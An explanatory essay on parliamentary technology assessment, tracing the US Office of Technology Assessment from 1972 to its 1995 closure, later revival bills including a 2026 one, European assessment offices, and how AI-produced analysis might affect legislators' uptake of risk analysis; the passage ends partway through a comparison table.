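# Would AI-produced technology risk analysis shape regulation? Evidence from parliamentary technology assessment

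## What technology assessment is, and what AI would change in producing it

Technology assessment is the study of a technology's likely benefits, harms and policy options, made to inform a public decision. Offices that serve a parliament, either from inside it or under contract, do much of this work. The model for most of them was the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which Congress created in 1972 and closed in 1995. Germany's parliament has the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB), and an institute of the Austrian Academy of Sciences does the same job for Austria's parliament. The European Parliamentary Technology Assessment network (EPTA) links such offices. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, people in and around these offices have asked how much of the work a language model (software that generates text after training on a very large body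 of writing) could do. Whether legislators would take notice of the result is a separate question, which depends on how they use analysis in general.

### What the 1972 Act asked for

Technology assessment has no single authoritative definition, according to *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), a report by the Congressional Research Service, which writes briefings for members of the US Congress. The report relies instead on the law that set up the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), *The Technology Assessment Act of 1972*, which told the office to provide "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology. Giving early indications means working before the evidence is in. The office also had to identify benefits as well as dangers. *The Genie in the Bottle*, a commentary in the magazine Resources, similarly argued when the Act was new that assessment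 could speed up a technology as well as slow it down. Technology risk analysis covers only the adverse impacts.

Congress directed the office to identify impacts, trace cause and effect where possible, find other ways of reaching the same goal, compare them, and point out where research was missing. The list did not include recommending a course of action. The findings were to be "one factor" in Congress's consideration of pending matters, particularly when the government might support, manage or regulate a technology. Governments have since widened the brief. In *Technology assessment for emerging technology*, the OECD says that current demands on the field include informing public opinion and guiding research and development.

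An assessment office mainly produces long reports that end in options. For a new pesticide, the options might be no action, labelling, more research or a ban, each presented with its likely consequences. Staff also brief committees and testify at hearings. OTA produced about 750 documents in its lifetime, including full assessments, background papers, technical memoranda, case studies and workshop proceedings. In Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies*, a former insider recalled the effort that went into one-page versions, which the office called "Senator-sized summaries".

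### Two routes into regulation

Analysis can inform regulation either when a legislature writes or amends a law or when an agency writes a rule under an existing law. For example, a statute may require an environmental regulator to keep a class of chemicals at safe levels, and the regulator then decides what those levels are.

Assessment offices work for legislatures, so the first route is direct. Their reports reach agencies indirectly, when an official reads the published version or a committee chair quotes it to an agency head during a hearing. The two routes also require different things of an analysis. A bill needs votes, while an American agency needs legal authority and a written record that can withstand a lawsuit. A technical finding that persuades no legislator might therefore still be very useful to an agency writing a rule.

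Regulation is also only one way a government can act on a technology. The Congressional Research Service lists it alongside research funding, infrastructure, tax, trade, intellectual property and education. A report could therefore have plenty of uptake, meaning any traceable use by a decision maker, from a changed view to a changed clause, without changing any regulation.

### Five steps from request to action

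For an analysis to have an effect, roughly this has to happen:

1. Someone with a decision to make asks for it.
2. It arrives in time for the decision.
3. Staff read it.
4. Both sides believe it.
5. Someone acts on it.

At OTA, the first step was a formal request. A committee chair could request a study, alone or on behalf of the senior minority member or a majority of the committee. The OTA board, which had six senators and six representatives split evenly by party, could also request one, as could the director after consulting the board. An office can publish a study that nobody requested, but then no reader is waiting for it.

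Critics repeatedly told Congress that OTA took too long to define a study, gather evidence and expert opinion, and write up the results. According to the General Accounting Office's *Use of Policy Information and Analysis in the Congress* (1981), analysis gets used when decision makers know about it at the moment they decide. Many good reports don't meet that condition.

The Statecraft interviewee thought that staff read OTA's reports more than members did. Weiss (1989), in *Congressional committees as users of analysis*, interviewed staff and found that they gave more weight to information when they knew and trusted its source and understood the source's political motives. This suggests that a source with a known slant can be more useful to a committee than one whose slant is unclear, which is a problem for any new source, human or AI.

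Most of the discouraging evidence concerns the last step. Patashnik (2019), in *Can Congress Do Policy Analysis*, reports that empirical studies have uniformly found that policy analysis has little independent effect on what Congress decides. He also thinks people draw too bleak a conclusion from this, partly because they hold Congress to a standard it could never meet.

As a made-up example, if an analysis had an independent 70% chance of passing each of the five steps, it would get through all five about 17% of the time. If a new tool raised the chance at step two to 95%, the total would rise to about 23%. The steps are not really independent (a chair who asks for a study is more likely to have someone read it), so the arithmetic is only illustrative. But a large improvement at one step can still produce only a small improvement overall, and most proposed uses of AI affect one or two steps.

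### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

Researchers who study science advice usually explain its success or failure in terms of salience, credibility and legitimacy, three categories that come from *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002). Advice is salient if it bears on a choice the decision maker faces at the time, credible if she finds it scientifically plausible and technically adequate, and legitimate if she thinks the process behind it was fair and took her side's concerns into account. All three are judgements, so a state geologist can find a report credible while the farmer whose well it describes finds it worthless. Of the five steps, salience mostly governs the first three, while credibility and legitimacy govern the fourth. None of them covers the fifth, where votes, lobbying and party discipline matter.

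Cash and colleagues argue that advice tends to fail if it falls below a threshold on any one condition, however well it does on the others. Their example for salience is the Global Biodiversity Assessment, which the parties to the biodiversity treaty largely ignored because it answered questions they were not asking. For legitimacy, they cite the early years of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, when participants from developing countries objected to how few of their own scientists were involved.

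The group also found that raising one condition often lowers another. If legislators help to choose the questions, the answers will be more relevant, but opponents can say that politicians steered the science. If scientists keep their distance from legislators to protect their independence, they lose touch with what the committee needs to know. Including more interest groups makes the process fairer but can pull the study away from the question that prompted it. The group's follow-up article, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), puts this more strongly: "most efforts to enhance one succeed at the expense of the others" (quoted by Erica Goldman in the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part*, 2026). In Goldman's reading, OTA earned credibility and legitimacy but never salience.

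The trade-off is only a tendency, and one of the group's cases shows a way around it. In southwest Nebraska, farmers and state water managers chose the questions to study with a model of a shrinking aquifer, such as what a cap on pumping would do. Federal and university scientists built the model under ordinary peer review, and a local water manager and a county farm adviser relayed messages between the two groups. Nobody played that role in parts of Texas over the same aquifer. By the late 1990s, several local districts there wanted to regulate pumping but lacked the analysis to persuade their constituents that regulation was worthwhile or to show which rules would work.

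The framework is based on case studies, mostly of water, climate forecasts, farming and fisheries. Nobody has measured where the thresholds lie, and it is easy to find a condition that any ignored report missed after the fact. The framework works better as a checklist than as a prediction. *Salience, Credibility and Legitimacy in a Rapidly Shifting World* (Cash and Belloy, 2020), co-written by one of the framework's creators, reconsiders it in light of digital technology and "post-truth" politics and tentatively concludes that it still looks useful.

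### Boundary organisations

An organisation can answer to both sides, as the Nebraska go-betweens did. David Guston, who studies science policy, popularised the term boundary organisation for a body between science and politics that serves and is accountable to both. OTA had a board of legislators and an advisory council of mostly outside experts.

*Generative AI in Policy-Oriented Technology Assessment* (Jahnel, Nentwich and colleagues, 2025) describes TAB's procedure, and four of its six authors work there. Members of the Bundestag propose topics, and a small cross-party group of members chooses among them by consensus. TAB's researchers then run the project with outside specialists and write a report that includes options for action. The cross-party group comments on the draft, the researchers may revise it, and the group approves the final text, again by consensus.

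Jahnel and colleagues' claim that this last approval guarantees a neutral, non-partisan result seems too strong. Consensus makes it hard for any party to disown the report later, which helps a lot at step four, but it could also tempt authors to soften a finding that one party dislikes.

### Three ways to use research

"Use" has several meanings, and people who mean different things by it can argue unproductively about whether assessments matter. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) sets out a typology of use, taken largely from Weiss.

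Instrumental use is the kind most people picture, where research decides a point: a committee takes an exposure limit from a report and puts it in a bill. In conceptual use the research changes how people see the issue, as when members who had treated data breaches as a police matter begin to treat them as a product-safety matter. Symbolic use is when someone cites research for a decision already made. (The National Research Council separates out a "tactical" use, in which people deploy evidence as ammunition, but for most purposes that sits comfortably with the symbolic kind.)

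Instrumental use is rare. By one estimate that the Council cites, programmes with clear evidence of effectiveness received about $1.2 billion, or less than 0.2%, of the $670 billion that the US government spent on nonmilitary discretionary programmes in 2011. Weiss suggested in the 1970s that conceptual use, in which ideas gradually change how officials think, was probably the most common kind. But congressional staff she later interviewed said they used analysis mainly for political advantage, though also as a warning of trouble and as guidance on particular issues, and she found little sign of anyone rethinking a problem because of it. Conceptual use may happen too slowly for the people involved to notice. The Council doubts that users can tell the kinds apart in their own behaviour, and researchers tracing reports to decisions can document instrumental use much more easily than a gradual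 change of mind.

Symbolic use only partly deserves its bad reputation. The Council points out that when a politician argues from evidence, it is harder for opponents to leave that evidence unanswered.

### Where AI would come in

AI-assisted and AI-produced analysis raise different problems. In AI-assisted analysis, AI does part of the work and named experts check and sign the result. In AI-produced analysis, AI writes the whole document, with little or no expert review. The distinction depends on whether someone competent has checked the content and takes responsibility for it, so putting a person's name on an unchecked report does not make it AI-assisted.

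Most legislators cannot judge technical evidence directly. Cash and colleagues observe that people in this position judge "by proxy", looking at who took part, how the process ran, and whether the organisation has been right before. An expert's signature is one such proxy. AI-produced analysis has no such signature, so it would have to rely on the other proxies, and a track record takes years to build.

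The case for using AI began with saving time. In October 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old, *AI tools as science policy advisers* (Tyler, Akerlof and colleagues, 2023), a commentary in Nature, proposed tools that would sift and summarise scientific evidence for policymakers. A summary of the commentary by CSET, the Georgetown University centre where two of the authors worked, names the two main tasks as evidence synthesis (gathering and weighing the existing research on one question) and drafting policy briefs. The proposal was for AI-assisted analysis that would give human science advisers more capacity. Chris Tyler, the lead author and a former science adviser in the House of Commons, later told the Velocity of Content podcast, in *Government Policy, Science Research, and Machine Authors* (2024), how long he used to spend scoping new committee inquiries. He expected AI to speed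 up the "donkey work". The commentary, a forecast about early chatbots, also raised concerns about lost jobs, over-reliance on the tools, and AI-generated disinformation that could undermine democracies.

By February 2025, Jahnel and colleagues had proposed a longer list of tasks for AI. It could search the literature, including papers in languages the team cannot read, and summarise it for different audiences. For foresight, the structured study of possible futures, it could scan large sets of documents for emerging research areas and gaps. It could also forecast by scenario, working out what might follow as the analyst changes one variable at a time. It could help draft options by collecting solutions that other authors have already discussed, and review drafts for slant from the viewpoints of different groups. Jahnel and colleagues also want it to follow committee calendars, so that briefs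 come out while members still care about the subject.

Most of these would help with steps two and three, and following the calendar might help with step one. Reviewing for slant could help with step four if the other side trusts the reviewer, but nothing on the list would help with step five.

Jahnel and colleagues are nevertheless wary. Their claim that nobody should expect logical problem-solving from language models is now out of date. But they also warn about invented facts and sources, and competent people still have to check the output before anyone relies on it, which uses up some of the time saved. AI therefore speeds up an office's analysis only to the extent that checking a draft is quicker than writing one. Checking might not be much quicker for a new technology with few publications, where the expert has to go back to every source anyway.

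Their paper also raises objections about legitimacy that better models alone would not resolve, even if they never made a mistake. Private companies choose the training data and mostly do not disclose it. The same question can produce a different answer when it is asked again or reworded, which would help opponents show that the office could have reached another conclusion. European parliaments would also come to depend on American and Chinese suppliers. Researchers at the Austrian institute and at a sister institute in Karlsruhe had already begun trying the tools in their own work.

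## The US Office of Technology Assessment, 1972 to 1995, and attempts to revive it

OTA is the best-known case of an assessment office that lost its funding despite doing careful work and winning respect in both parties. People still disagree about why it closed. The reason matters because AI would mostly help an assessment office work faster, and slowness is only one of at least five explanations for the closure.

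### Why Congress wanted its own experts

In the 1960s, the committees that oversaw federal research spending relied on expert witnesses from the executive branch. Kate Kohn points out in the Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026) that those witnesses were also the people who would spend the money. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that "faceless technocrats in long, white coats" were making decisions that belonged to Congress. When the House debated the OTA bill in 1972, Representative Charles Mosher, a Republican, told his colleagues that the executive agencies had them "constantly outmanned and outgunned".

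Congress wanted a counterweight to the White House as well as better information. Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019), an essay sceptical of reviving OTA, emphasises the first motive. Both parties wanted to check the president in 1972, and an office created for that reason is vulnerable when that wish fades.

Technology assessment had critics from the start. One academic told a House hearing in 1970 that it was "conceptually impossible", because societies are too complicated for anyone to trace a technology's effects even in hindsight, and that markets should do the job instead. Some defenders of free enterprise called it "technology arrestment". Others made the more practical argument, which critics repeated in 1995, that the Congressional Research Service or Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), could do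 the work for less money.

### How the office worked

The evenly split OTA board set the office's policies and hired its director, who sat on the board without a vote. The chair passed between the House and the Senate with each new Congress. By 1988 the board's members included the chairs of most of the committees that dealt with science and technology, which gave OTA a lot of informal power. Peter Blair, a former assistant director, told Statecraft that OTA never used its right to subpoena documents, because it could ask a board member to help when an agency was reluctant to share data.

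A study usually began with a committee chair's request. OTA then assembled a small team, hired contractors for the specialist parts and convened an advisory panel that deliberately included experts and interest groups who disagreed. In the early years contractors did most of the work, and congressional staff found their reports too technical to use. OTA's permanent staff therefore took over the writing and used the contractors' papers as raw material. Outside experts reviewed the draft, and the published report set out policy options and their likely consequences. OTA recommended a policy only in its first assessment, and Blair thinks the office soon recognised this as a mistake. He grants that some readers might have inferred a preference from how a later report described its options.

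Congress gave OTA $2 million in fiscal year 1974 and $21.3 million in fiscal year 1995, its highest funding in cash terms. Adjusted for inflation, funding peaked in 1992 at $35.1 million in 2019 dollars. Congress capped the staff at 143 from 1985 onwards, but budget documents list as many as 210 people in 1993, perhaps because OTA had started to count its contractors. OTA produced about 750 documents, or about thirty a year, and a full assessment could take 18 months or more.

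### How OTA earned trust

OTA's first years went badly. Erica Goldman reports in an October 2026 article for the Federation of American Scientists that by 1977 the founding director and the board's Republican vice chair had left, and Congress had cut the office's budget. A New York Times columnist had also accused Senator Edward Kennedy of taking control of the office. The accusation had some basis, since board members had placed their own aides on the staff.

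The second director, Russell Peterson, tried to move OTA towards foresight by drawing up a list of priority topics for the office to study before anyone requested them. The committee chairs on the board saw that his priorities would leave less money and staff for their own, and his tenure was short. At a 1979 hearing, Senator Jim Sasser, who chaired the subcommittee that set OTA's budget, passed on complaints that OTA's studies were mediocre, duplicated other agencies' work, and mostly ended up "in the warehouse gathering dust".

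As a remedy, the board withdrew from hiring and from selecting advisory panels. John Gibbons, who became director in 1979, tried to keep OTA out of partisan fights but still let committees set most of the agenda. Politicians kept control of the questions but no longer chose who answered them, a division of labour close to that in the Nebraska aquifer study.

The accusation that OTA favoured Kennedy persisted after the attempt to remedy it. In *Fat City*, a 1980 book on government waste, the journalist Donald Lambro wrote that OTA's reports concentrated on Kennedy's concerns and always matched his views. OTA took about a decade to build a reputation for credibility with both parties. In 1988 an Associated Press headline called it a "nonpartisan player". A 1991 study by the conservative American Enterprise Institute and the centre-left Brookings Institution found that members of both parties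 considered OTA "highly credible", largely because it avoided taking firm positions on policy.

### The missile defence papers

OTA faced its hardest test over the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's 1983 plan to shield the United States from ballistic missiles. In 1984 OTA published a background paper on the plan by Ashton Carter, then an academic and later Secretary of Defense. Carter considered only whether the shield would work, and his conclusion was discouraging. The Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw the paper.

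Gibbons picked three analysts to review the paper. They commended it and told him not to withdraw it, and he didn't. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, reported in *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment* (1984) that experts from the missile defence programme and from Los Alamos National Laboratory disputed the paper's accuracy. It also alleged that the paper disclosed sensitive information, that Gibbons's reviewers were unsympathetic to missile defence, and that at least one OTA division had put discrediting the programme "ahead of balanced and objective analysis". OTA published two full assessments of the programme, in 1985 and 1988, both critical. In 1988 Senator Jesse Helms called its work on the subject "both pernicious and distorted".

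Blair, who was there, says that the dispute was largely technical and that the evidence clearly showed the system would not work as first envisaged. Rush Holt, a physicist who later served in the House, said much the same in 2016. Both men are partisans of OTA, but the Heritage paper only partly supports OTA's critics. It praised OTA's independence and found its quality controls as careful as those of its sister agencies. Its main concern was about products that the board had neither requested nor reviewed. That concern was reasonable, because the procedures that made OTA credible, such as the board's scrutiny and a mixed panel, were built for full assessments, and OTA could release a background paper with less of that protection.

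In the dispute, Gibbons could defend the paper because he could point to a physicist who had written it and three people who had read it and stood by it. An office publishing AI-produced analysis would have had nobody to point to.

### The closure in 1995

Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1994 after promising in their Contract with America to shrink government, including Congress's own support agencies. The new House never formally appointed its members to the OTA board, so only senators oversaw the office in its last months.

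The House Appropriations Committee proposed ending OTA's funding. It wrote that the Congressional Research Service or GAO could take on any functions still needed, with the National Academy of Sciences, universities and private bodies filling in. Ron Packard, who chaired the subcommittee responsible, told the House that OTA had "done a good job" and had "good, solid professionals". But he argued that other agencies did the same thing, that OTA had strayed into subjects beyond science, and that it had "outgrown its usefulness".

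Amo Houghton, a Republican, proposed a compromise amendment that would have moved most of OTA's money and analysts into the Congressional Research Service. Henry Hyde, a prominent conservative, spoke for it, saying that 50 of 190 jobs would go and the budget would fall from $22 million to $15 million, but Congress would "not lose the function". A Congressional Research Service history says the amendment did not pass, but it also quotes a Senate committee report saying that the House had adopted an amendment transferring OTA's functions. The committee opposed the transfer because a merger would "substantially harm" the research service. Either way, the compromise failed. In the Senate, Daniel Inouye argued that GAO's auditors and overworked researchers elsewhere could not replace a specialist body, but his effort to save OTA also failed.

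President Clinton vetoed the first version of the spending bill because Congress was funding itself before finishing the rest of the government's budget, not because of OTA. An identical bill became law soon afterwards, with $3.6 million to close the office. Congress did not repeal the 1972 Act, so OTA still exists in law.

### Five explanations

The official reason for closing OTA was that it duplicated other agencies' work. Packard was not the first to say so, since Sasser had heard the same complaint in 1979. But this reason fits badly with what followed. Congress never directed the Congressional Research Service to do technology assessments. GAO published its first in November 2002, seven years after the closure, and none between April 2005 and July 2010. If these agencies had already been doing "very much the same thing", there should be earlier assessments on record. The Senate committee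 that blocked the merger also thought the two bodies' purposes and methods "quite different". OTA probably did overlap with other agencies on particular topics, but none of them was doing its whole job.

Lateness is a more plausible reason for OTA's closure, but Congress did not act as if lateness was what bothered it. Supporters and critics alike complained that reports came late, perhaps more than they complained about anything else. Robert Walker, a Republican who had chaired the House science committee, said in 2001 that too many reports came well after the decision. Yet the substitutes that Packard's committee recommended included the National Academy of Sciences, whose studies took 18 months on average, after six to nine months of contract negotiations. The complaints had also changed over time. Early critics said that OTA produced too many short analyses, and later ones said that it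 neglected committees' needs in favour of long-range studies.

How much AI could shorten the 18 months also depends on how that time was spent. AI can speed up evidence collection and much of the drafting. It does less to speed up peer review or the work of a panel whose members disagree, and the panel was a large part of why people trusted the result.

Bias is the explanation that outsiders tend to reach for first. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, emphasises the conservative enemies that OTA made over missile defence. Newt Gingrich, the Speaker of the House in 1995, called it "a staff-driven bureaucracy made up largely of liberal Democrats". He also thought that members should hear from scientists directly. (Supporters replied, according to Communications of the ACM, that it was absurd to expect every member to find the right scientists and pick out what mattered for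 policy.)

The timing counts against bias as the main cause of OTA's closure. The worst of the quarrel came in 1984, when Republicans held both the White House and the Senate, and OTA's funding kept growing. Packard did not base his case on bias in the floor debate, and two Republicans led the attempt to save the office. Blair does not think the missile reports were the main factor. Gibbons seems to have been more pessimistic. He warned in 2005 that a revived OTA would not be safe if its studies kept proving inconvenient to vested interests. Blair now agrees with him about the present, but not about 1995.

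Richard Sclove, writing for the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars, made a subtler version of the charge, arguing that OTA gave a misleading impression that policy analysis can be objective. Someone has to decide which effects of a technology are relevant and what counts as a harm, and those are value judgements even if every fact is right. This seems logically sound to me but weak as an explanation of the closure, since nobody abolishes an agency over whether its analysis can be objective. The argument will apply in full to AI systems, whose judgements of relevance are harder to question than a panel's.

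The fourth explanation is that abolishing OTA was a symbolic act that required only a small budget cut. OTA cost about 1% of the legislative branch's budget, and according to Blair, closing it let the new majority claim to have abolished a whole agency. GAO lost far more people, 39% of its staff between 1992 and 1998, but it survived. The Houghton amendment is decent evidence for this explanation, because it offered a cut of about a third while keeping the work, and a majority interested only in efficiency might have been expected to take it. Congress also stopped funding the Administrative Conference of the United States, another small expert body, in the same year.

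Finally, OTA had few users to defend it, since its constituents were the leaders of the standing committees. When about a third of the membership turned over, Blair says, the newcomers "didn't know what OTA was, didn't care". Members who had never dealt with the office could treat it as just another expense.

These explanations are compatible. Probably the new majority wanted something to abolish, OTA was small enough to abolish completely, and hardly any new members had a reason to object. Late reports had lost it some potential supporters, and some Republicans were glad to see it close because of the missile defence quarrel. Members who admired its work could justify voting against it on grounds of duplication. Because there was only one closure, it is hard to say how much each factor mattered.

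### Neutrality and demand

*The Politics of Expertise in Congress*, by the political scientist Bruce Bimber, is the standard academic study of OTA's politics. It challenges the prevailing view of how experts become politicised and ties their strategies to the structure of the institution they serve. OTA served a board drawn from both parties and both chambers, and committee chairs who were often rivals. An office in that position is likely to lose a patron every time it takes a side, so neutrality is the safe course.

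An essay in Cato Unbound uses Bimber's work to explain the closure. Bimber observed that OTA's place in the policy process was "not as well formalized or institutionalized" as that of its sister agencies. For example, Congress needs the Congressional Budget Office's cost estimates to pass a bill, but it could pass any bill without reading OTA's reports. According to the essay, neutrality had left the office with few enemies but no constituency willing to fight for it. The historian Gregory Kunkle had made a similar point in 1995, when he warned that an office that dodged controversy to look unbiased "risks becoming invisible".

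The essay suggests that a less neutral OTA might have survived with the support of one party. This is hard to believe, because that party would almost certainly have been the Democrats, who had just lost both houses. The argument also overstates how much OTA avoided conflict, given that it stood by the Carter paper against the Pentagon. OTA also seems to have been most useful during heated disputes. When Congress was rewriting clean air law in the late 1980s, committee staff from both parties asked OTA's analysts to model how particular provisions would affect particular states. Both parties could turn to OTA because it was neutral, but few people were in a position to do so.

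Goldman makes the same point in terms of demand. She writes that OTA closed because "too few members ever used it", and that a new office will last only if it builds demand from the start as well as trust. Her organisation is campaigning for a new office and she gives no count of users, but Blair's account from inside OTA agrees with hers. Her broader claim that OTA never achieved salience is too sweeping, because Blair says the staff of committees that commissioned reports "devoured" them. OTA was salient to perhaps a few dozen people with power over the agenda and nearly irrelevant to the other members.

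This was partly due to the statute, which gave ordinary members no right to request a study. An office with 143 staff, whose main reports took 18 months, could hardly have served 535 members individually anyway. With AI, such an office might be able to do so today, because its staff could answer many small questions from members who would otherwise never have met them. This seems a better argument for AI-assisted analysis than the usual one about faster reports, though it is unclear whether those members would ask.

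### What replaced it

Congress first turned to the National Academies, private non-profit bodies that advise the government on science. The 1997–98 Congress requested or mandated 59 of their reports, compared with the usual 22 or so. By 2001–02 the number was back to about 22. The Congressional Research Service says the reason for the drop is unclear, but suggests falling demand, reports that did not suit Congress's needs, or tighter budgets. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, offers a plausible reason the reports may not have suited Congress. He says the Academies bring experts together to agree on a recommendation, when many members don't want instructions and would prefer a trustworthy list of options.

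The Congressional Research Service did not take over the OTA's work. It answers most questions within hours, days or weeks, and in 1999 it dispersed most of its science analysts among its other divisions. Blair considers the dispersal a serious dilution, while the service's management thought it improved the analysis.

That left GAO. In 2001 Congress told it to spend up to $500,000 on a trial assessment, and GAO chose to assess the use of biometrics, such as fingerprints and face recognition, at the border. It drew on 35 outside experts, whom the National Academies helped convene, and published the assessment in November 2002. Funding for the work was small and irregular for years afterwards. In 2004 senators restricted new assessments to topics supported by the leadership of both chambers. By April 2020 GAO had published 16 technology assessments, fewer than one a year.

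In January 2019, at Congress's direction, GAO created a team called Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics. It planned to grow from 49 staff to 70 within the year and eventually to between 100 and 140, which at full size would match OTA's old cap. But not all of its staff would assess technology, because the team also audits federal science programmes, writes best-practice guides on topics such as cost estimates, and runs a laboratory for new auditing methods. Washington Monthly's *How Congress Got Smart on Tech* (2023) still described it as a "little office" whose growth would depend on whether legislators trusted it and committees came to rely on it.

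Critics of the GAO team mostly point to the agency's culture. A Washington Post editorial in 2018 argued that an institution built on audits and investigations lacked a large permanent staff of subject experts whom legislators could get to know. The American Action Forum, a think tank, noted that GAO's reports offered few policy options. Blair would accept a home for the function inside GAO, but he thinks that OTA's strengths, such as peer review and access to expert staff and outside advisers, have not carried over. However, the team is much harder to abolish as a gesture than OTA was, because its parent agency does work that Congress cannot easily do without.

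The deeper problem may be Congress's limited capacity to use analysis. A 2019 National Academy of Public Administration study, ordered by Congress, found that the number of committee staff fell 38% between 1981 and 2015, and the number of hearings fell 63% over roughly the same period. Committee staff had been OTA's main readers. Harvard's Belfer Center concluded the same year that Congress is "one of the most advised bodies in the world" but receives more advice than it can absorb. If so, a tool that produces more analysis would make things worse unless it also helps a small, overloaded staff digest what they already have.

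### Attempts to revive it

Because the 1972 Act is still law, reviving OTA would take little more than money, a board and a director. Members of Congress have tried repeatedly to do so. Rush Holt introduced bills in 2001 and 2003 that would have given OTA $20 million a year, with 87 and 65 cosponsors, but neither got out of committee. Chuck Hagel, a Republican senator, included $25 million a year in an energy bill in 2007. In 2016 the House voted 223 to 179 against an amendment from Mark Takano, a California Democrat, for $2.5 million. Supporters came closest in 2019, when the House passed a spending bill with $6 million for OTA, but the final act left the money out.

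Congress revived the Administrative Conference in 2009 with $1.5 million after 14 years without funds, and was giving it $3.1 million by 2019, which is an encouraging precedent for reviving OTA. The National Academy of Public Administration was less hopeful about OTA and did not evaluate reviving it. Michael McCord, a member of the academy's panel, explained that after 25 years of Congress choosing not to revive the office, whether support for it would last was "a serious question".

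Partisanship is now the more obvious obstacle. Takano turned to a bill that would update the 1972 Act and rename the office the Congressional Office of Technology. LegiScan's *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2019) lists 51 Democratic supporters and one Republican for the 2019 version. Its 2022 page on the next version lists 32 Democrats and no Republicans. Both bills died in committee. The 2023 House bill had eleven Democratic cosponsors and again no Republicans, according to AIP, the American Institute of Physics. The Senate effort has been slightly more bipartisan. According to LegiScan's page on the Senate bill, the Republican Thom Tillis sponsored a version in 2019 and joined the Democrat Ben Ray Luján on another in 2023. A 2004 article in *The New Atlantis* argued that Republicans opposed a revival mainly because they believed OTA had been biased. Perceived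 bias may therefore explain the failed revivals better than it explains the closure. A new office that only one party wanted would also start with the reputation for bias that OTA took a decade to overcome.

### The 2026 bill

On 29 October 2026 Takano tried again, with the Democrats Don Beyer, Sean Casten and Bill Foster and, this time, a Republican, Jay Obernolte of California. The press release, *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (Office of Rep. Don Beyer, 2026), gives the speed of change in AI, fusion and biotechnology as the reason to act. Outside Congress, *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad* (Tudor, 2026) had called for a revival earlier that month. Kohn, who also argues for a revival, writes that lobbyists for AI companies are already taking draft bills around Congress, and that members who want to understand a technology should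 not have to depend on "the sparknotes from a salesman". Mosher made the same complaint in 1972 about depending on the executive agencies.

The bill, H.R. 10946, would require the new office to answer questions within two weeks (Will, 2026, *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*). The office would have to coordinate with GAO and the Congressional Research Service, and it could borrow scientists and engineers from universities and industry for up to a year. The Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act* describes a fast track for urgent questions alongside deeper, longer assessments.

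Its forerunner, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2023), seems largely designed to address criticisms of OTA. Any member could request a study. The office would try to take on equal numbers of requests from each party and would tell members how it had decided on their requests. Party leaders in each chamber would appoint the board jointly, and any member could argue for a topic before it once a year. Staff could also brief members and help with draft legislation, using existing research and expertise, "without the need for review by the Board".

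The last of these, quick and informal help, deserves more worry than it has had. It is the obvious way to address late reports and the lack of users, but Heritage attacked this sort of work, released without the board's scrutiny, in 1984. Two weeks is not long enough to convene a panel of people who disagree, so the fast answers would have to rely on the credibility of the slow assessments. With so little time, staff will also be tempted to let AI do most of the drafting. This could work well if the office already has a relevant assessment and an expert who knows it. For a new technology on which it has neither, a two-week answer could easily end up as AI-produced analysis issued under the office's name.

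The 2026 bill does not specify a funding amount. The most recent funding request was for $6 million, less than a third of OTA's last full budget even before adjusting for inflation. Will reported on 2 November that Congress had about two months left. If the bill has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

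## Assessment offices in Europe: which closed and which lasted

Several European parliaments set up assessment offices while OTA was still open, and others followed after it closed. All but the offices of Denmark and Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, still serve their parliaments. The Danish and Flemish parliaments decided to give up their offices within four weeks of each other in the autumn of 2011. The official reasons did not include bias or lateness, the recurring complaints about OTA.

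The surviving offices differ a lot in how they are organised, which raises the question of whether any particular arrangement helps an office survive. Most of the dates and governing bodies below come from the 2017 version of EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*.

### Four kinds of office

In Finland and France, the assessment office is a committee of politicians. Finland's Committee for the Future was set up in 1993 at the request of members of parliament, when a recession had pushed the country to build a national foresight system. In France, debates in the early 1980s on nuclear power, space and cable television convinced members of parliament that they could not assess the government's plans on their own, and in 1983 they voted unanimously to create OPECST. A committee like this is hard to close because its members would be abolishing their own seats on it, but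 it needs other people to do much of the analysis.

Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) is inside parliament, but it began outside as a charity funded by learned societies and scientific foundations. Both Houses took over the funding in 1992 and made POST permanent in 2000. In Sweden, a research unit in the parliament's administration has helped committees with assessments since 2007.

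The German Bundestag chooses a scientific institution by tender to run its technology assessment office, TAB, which works only for the Bundestag. Researchers in Karlsruhe won the first contract in 1990 and have run the office since.

The fourth kind is the independent public institute. The Dutch education ministry founded the Rathenau Instituut in 1986, with a decree that guarantees its autonomy, and by 2017 it had about 50 staff and €5 million a year. The government appoints the 15 members of the Norwegian Board of Technology from universities and business, but the national research council supervises the institute. The Danish Board of Technology was of this kind until 2012. The Flemish institute was too, but members of parliament filled half of its board.

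| Office | Kind | Founded | Governing body | Who picks topics | Present state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, Committee for the Future | Committee of members | 1993 | The committee | The committee | Open, full EPTA member |
| France, OPECST | Committee of members | 1983 | Deputies and senators | Other parliamentary bodies, which refer subjects to it | Open, full EPTA member |
| UK, POST | Inside parliament | 1989 | Board of members of both Houses and outside experts | The board | Open, full EPTA member |
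| Sweden, Evaluation and Research Unit | Inside parliament | 2007 (for assessments) | Parliament's administration | Committees, by request | Open, full EPTA member |
| Germany, TAB | Institute under contract | 1990 | The Bundestag's research committee | The committee, from proposals by all party groups and committees | Open, full EPTA member |
| Netherlands, Rathenau Instituut | Independent institute | 1986 | Board appointed by the minister | The board | Open, full EPTA member |
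| Norway, Board of Technology | Independent institute | 1999 | Board appointed by the government | The board | Open, full EPTA member |
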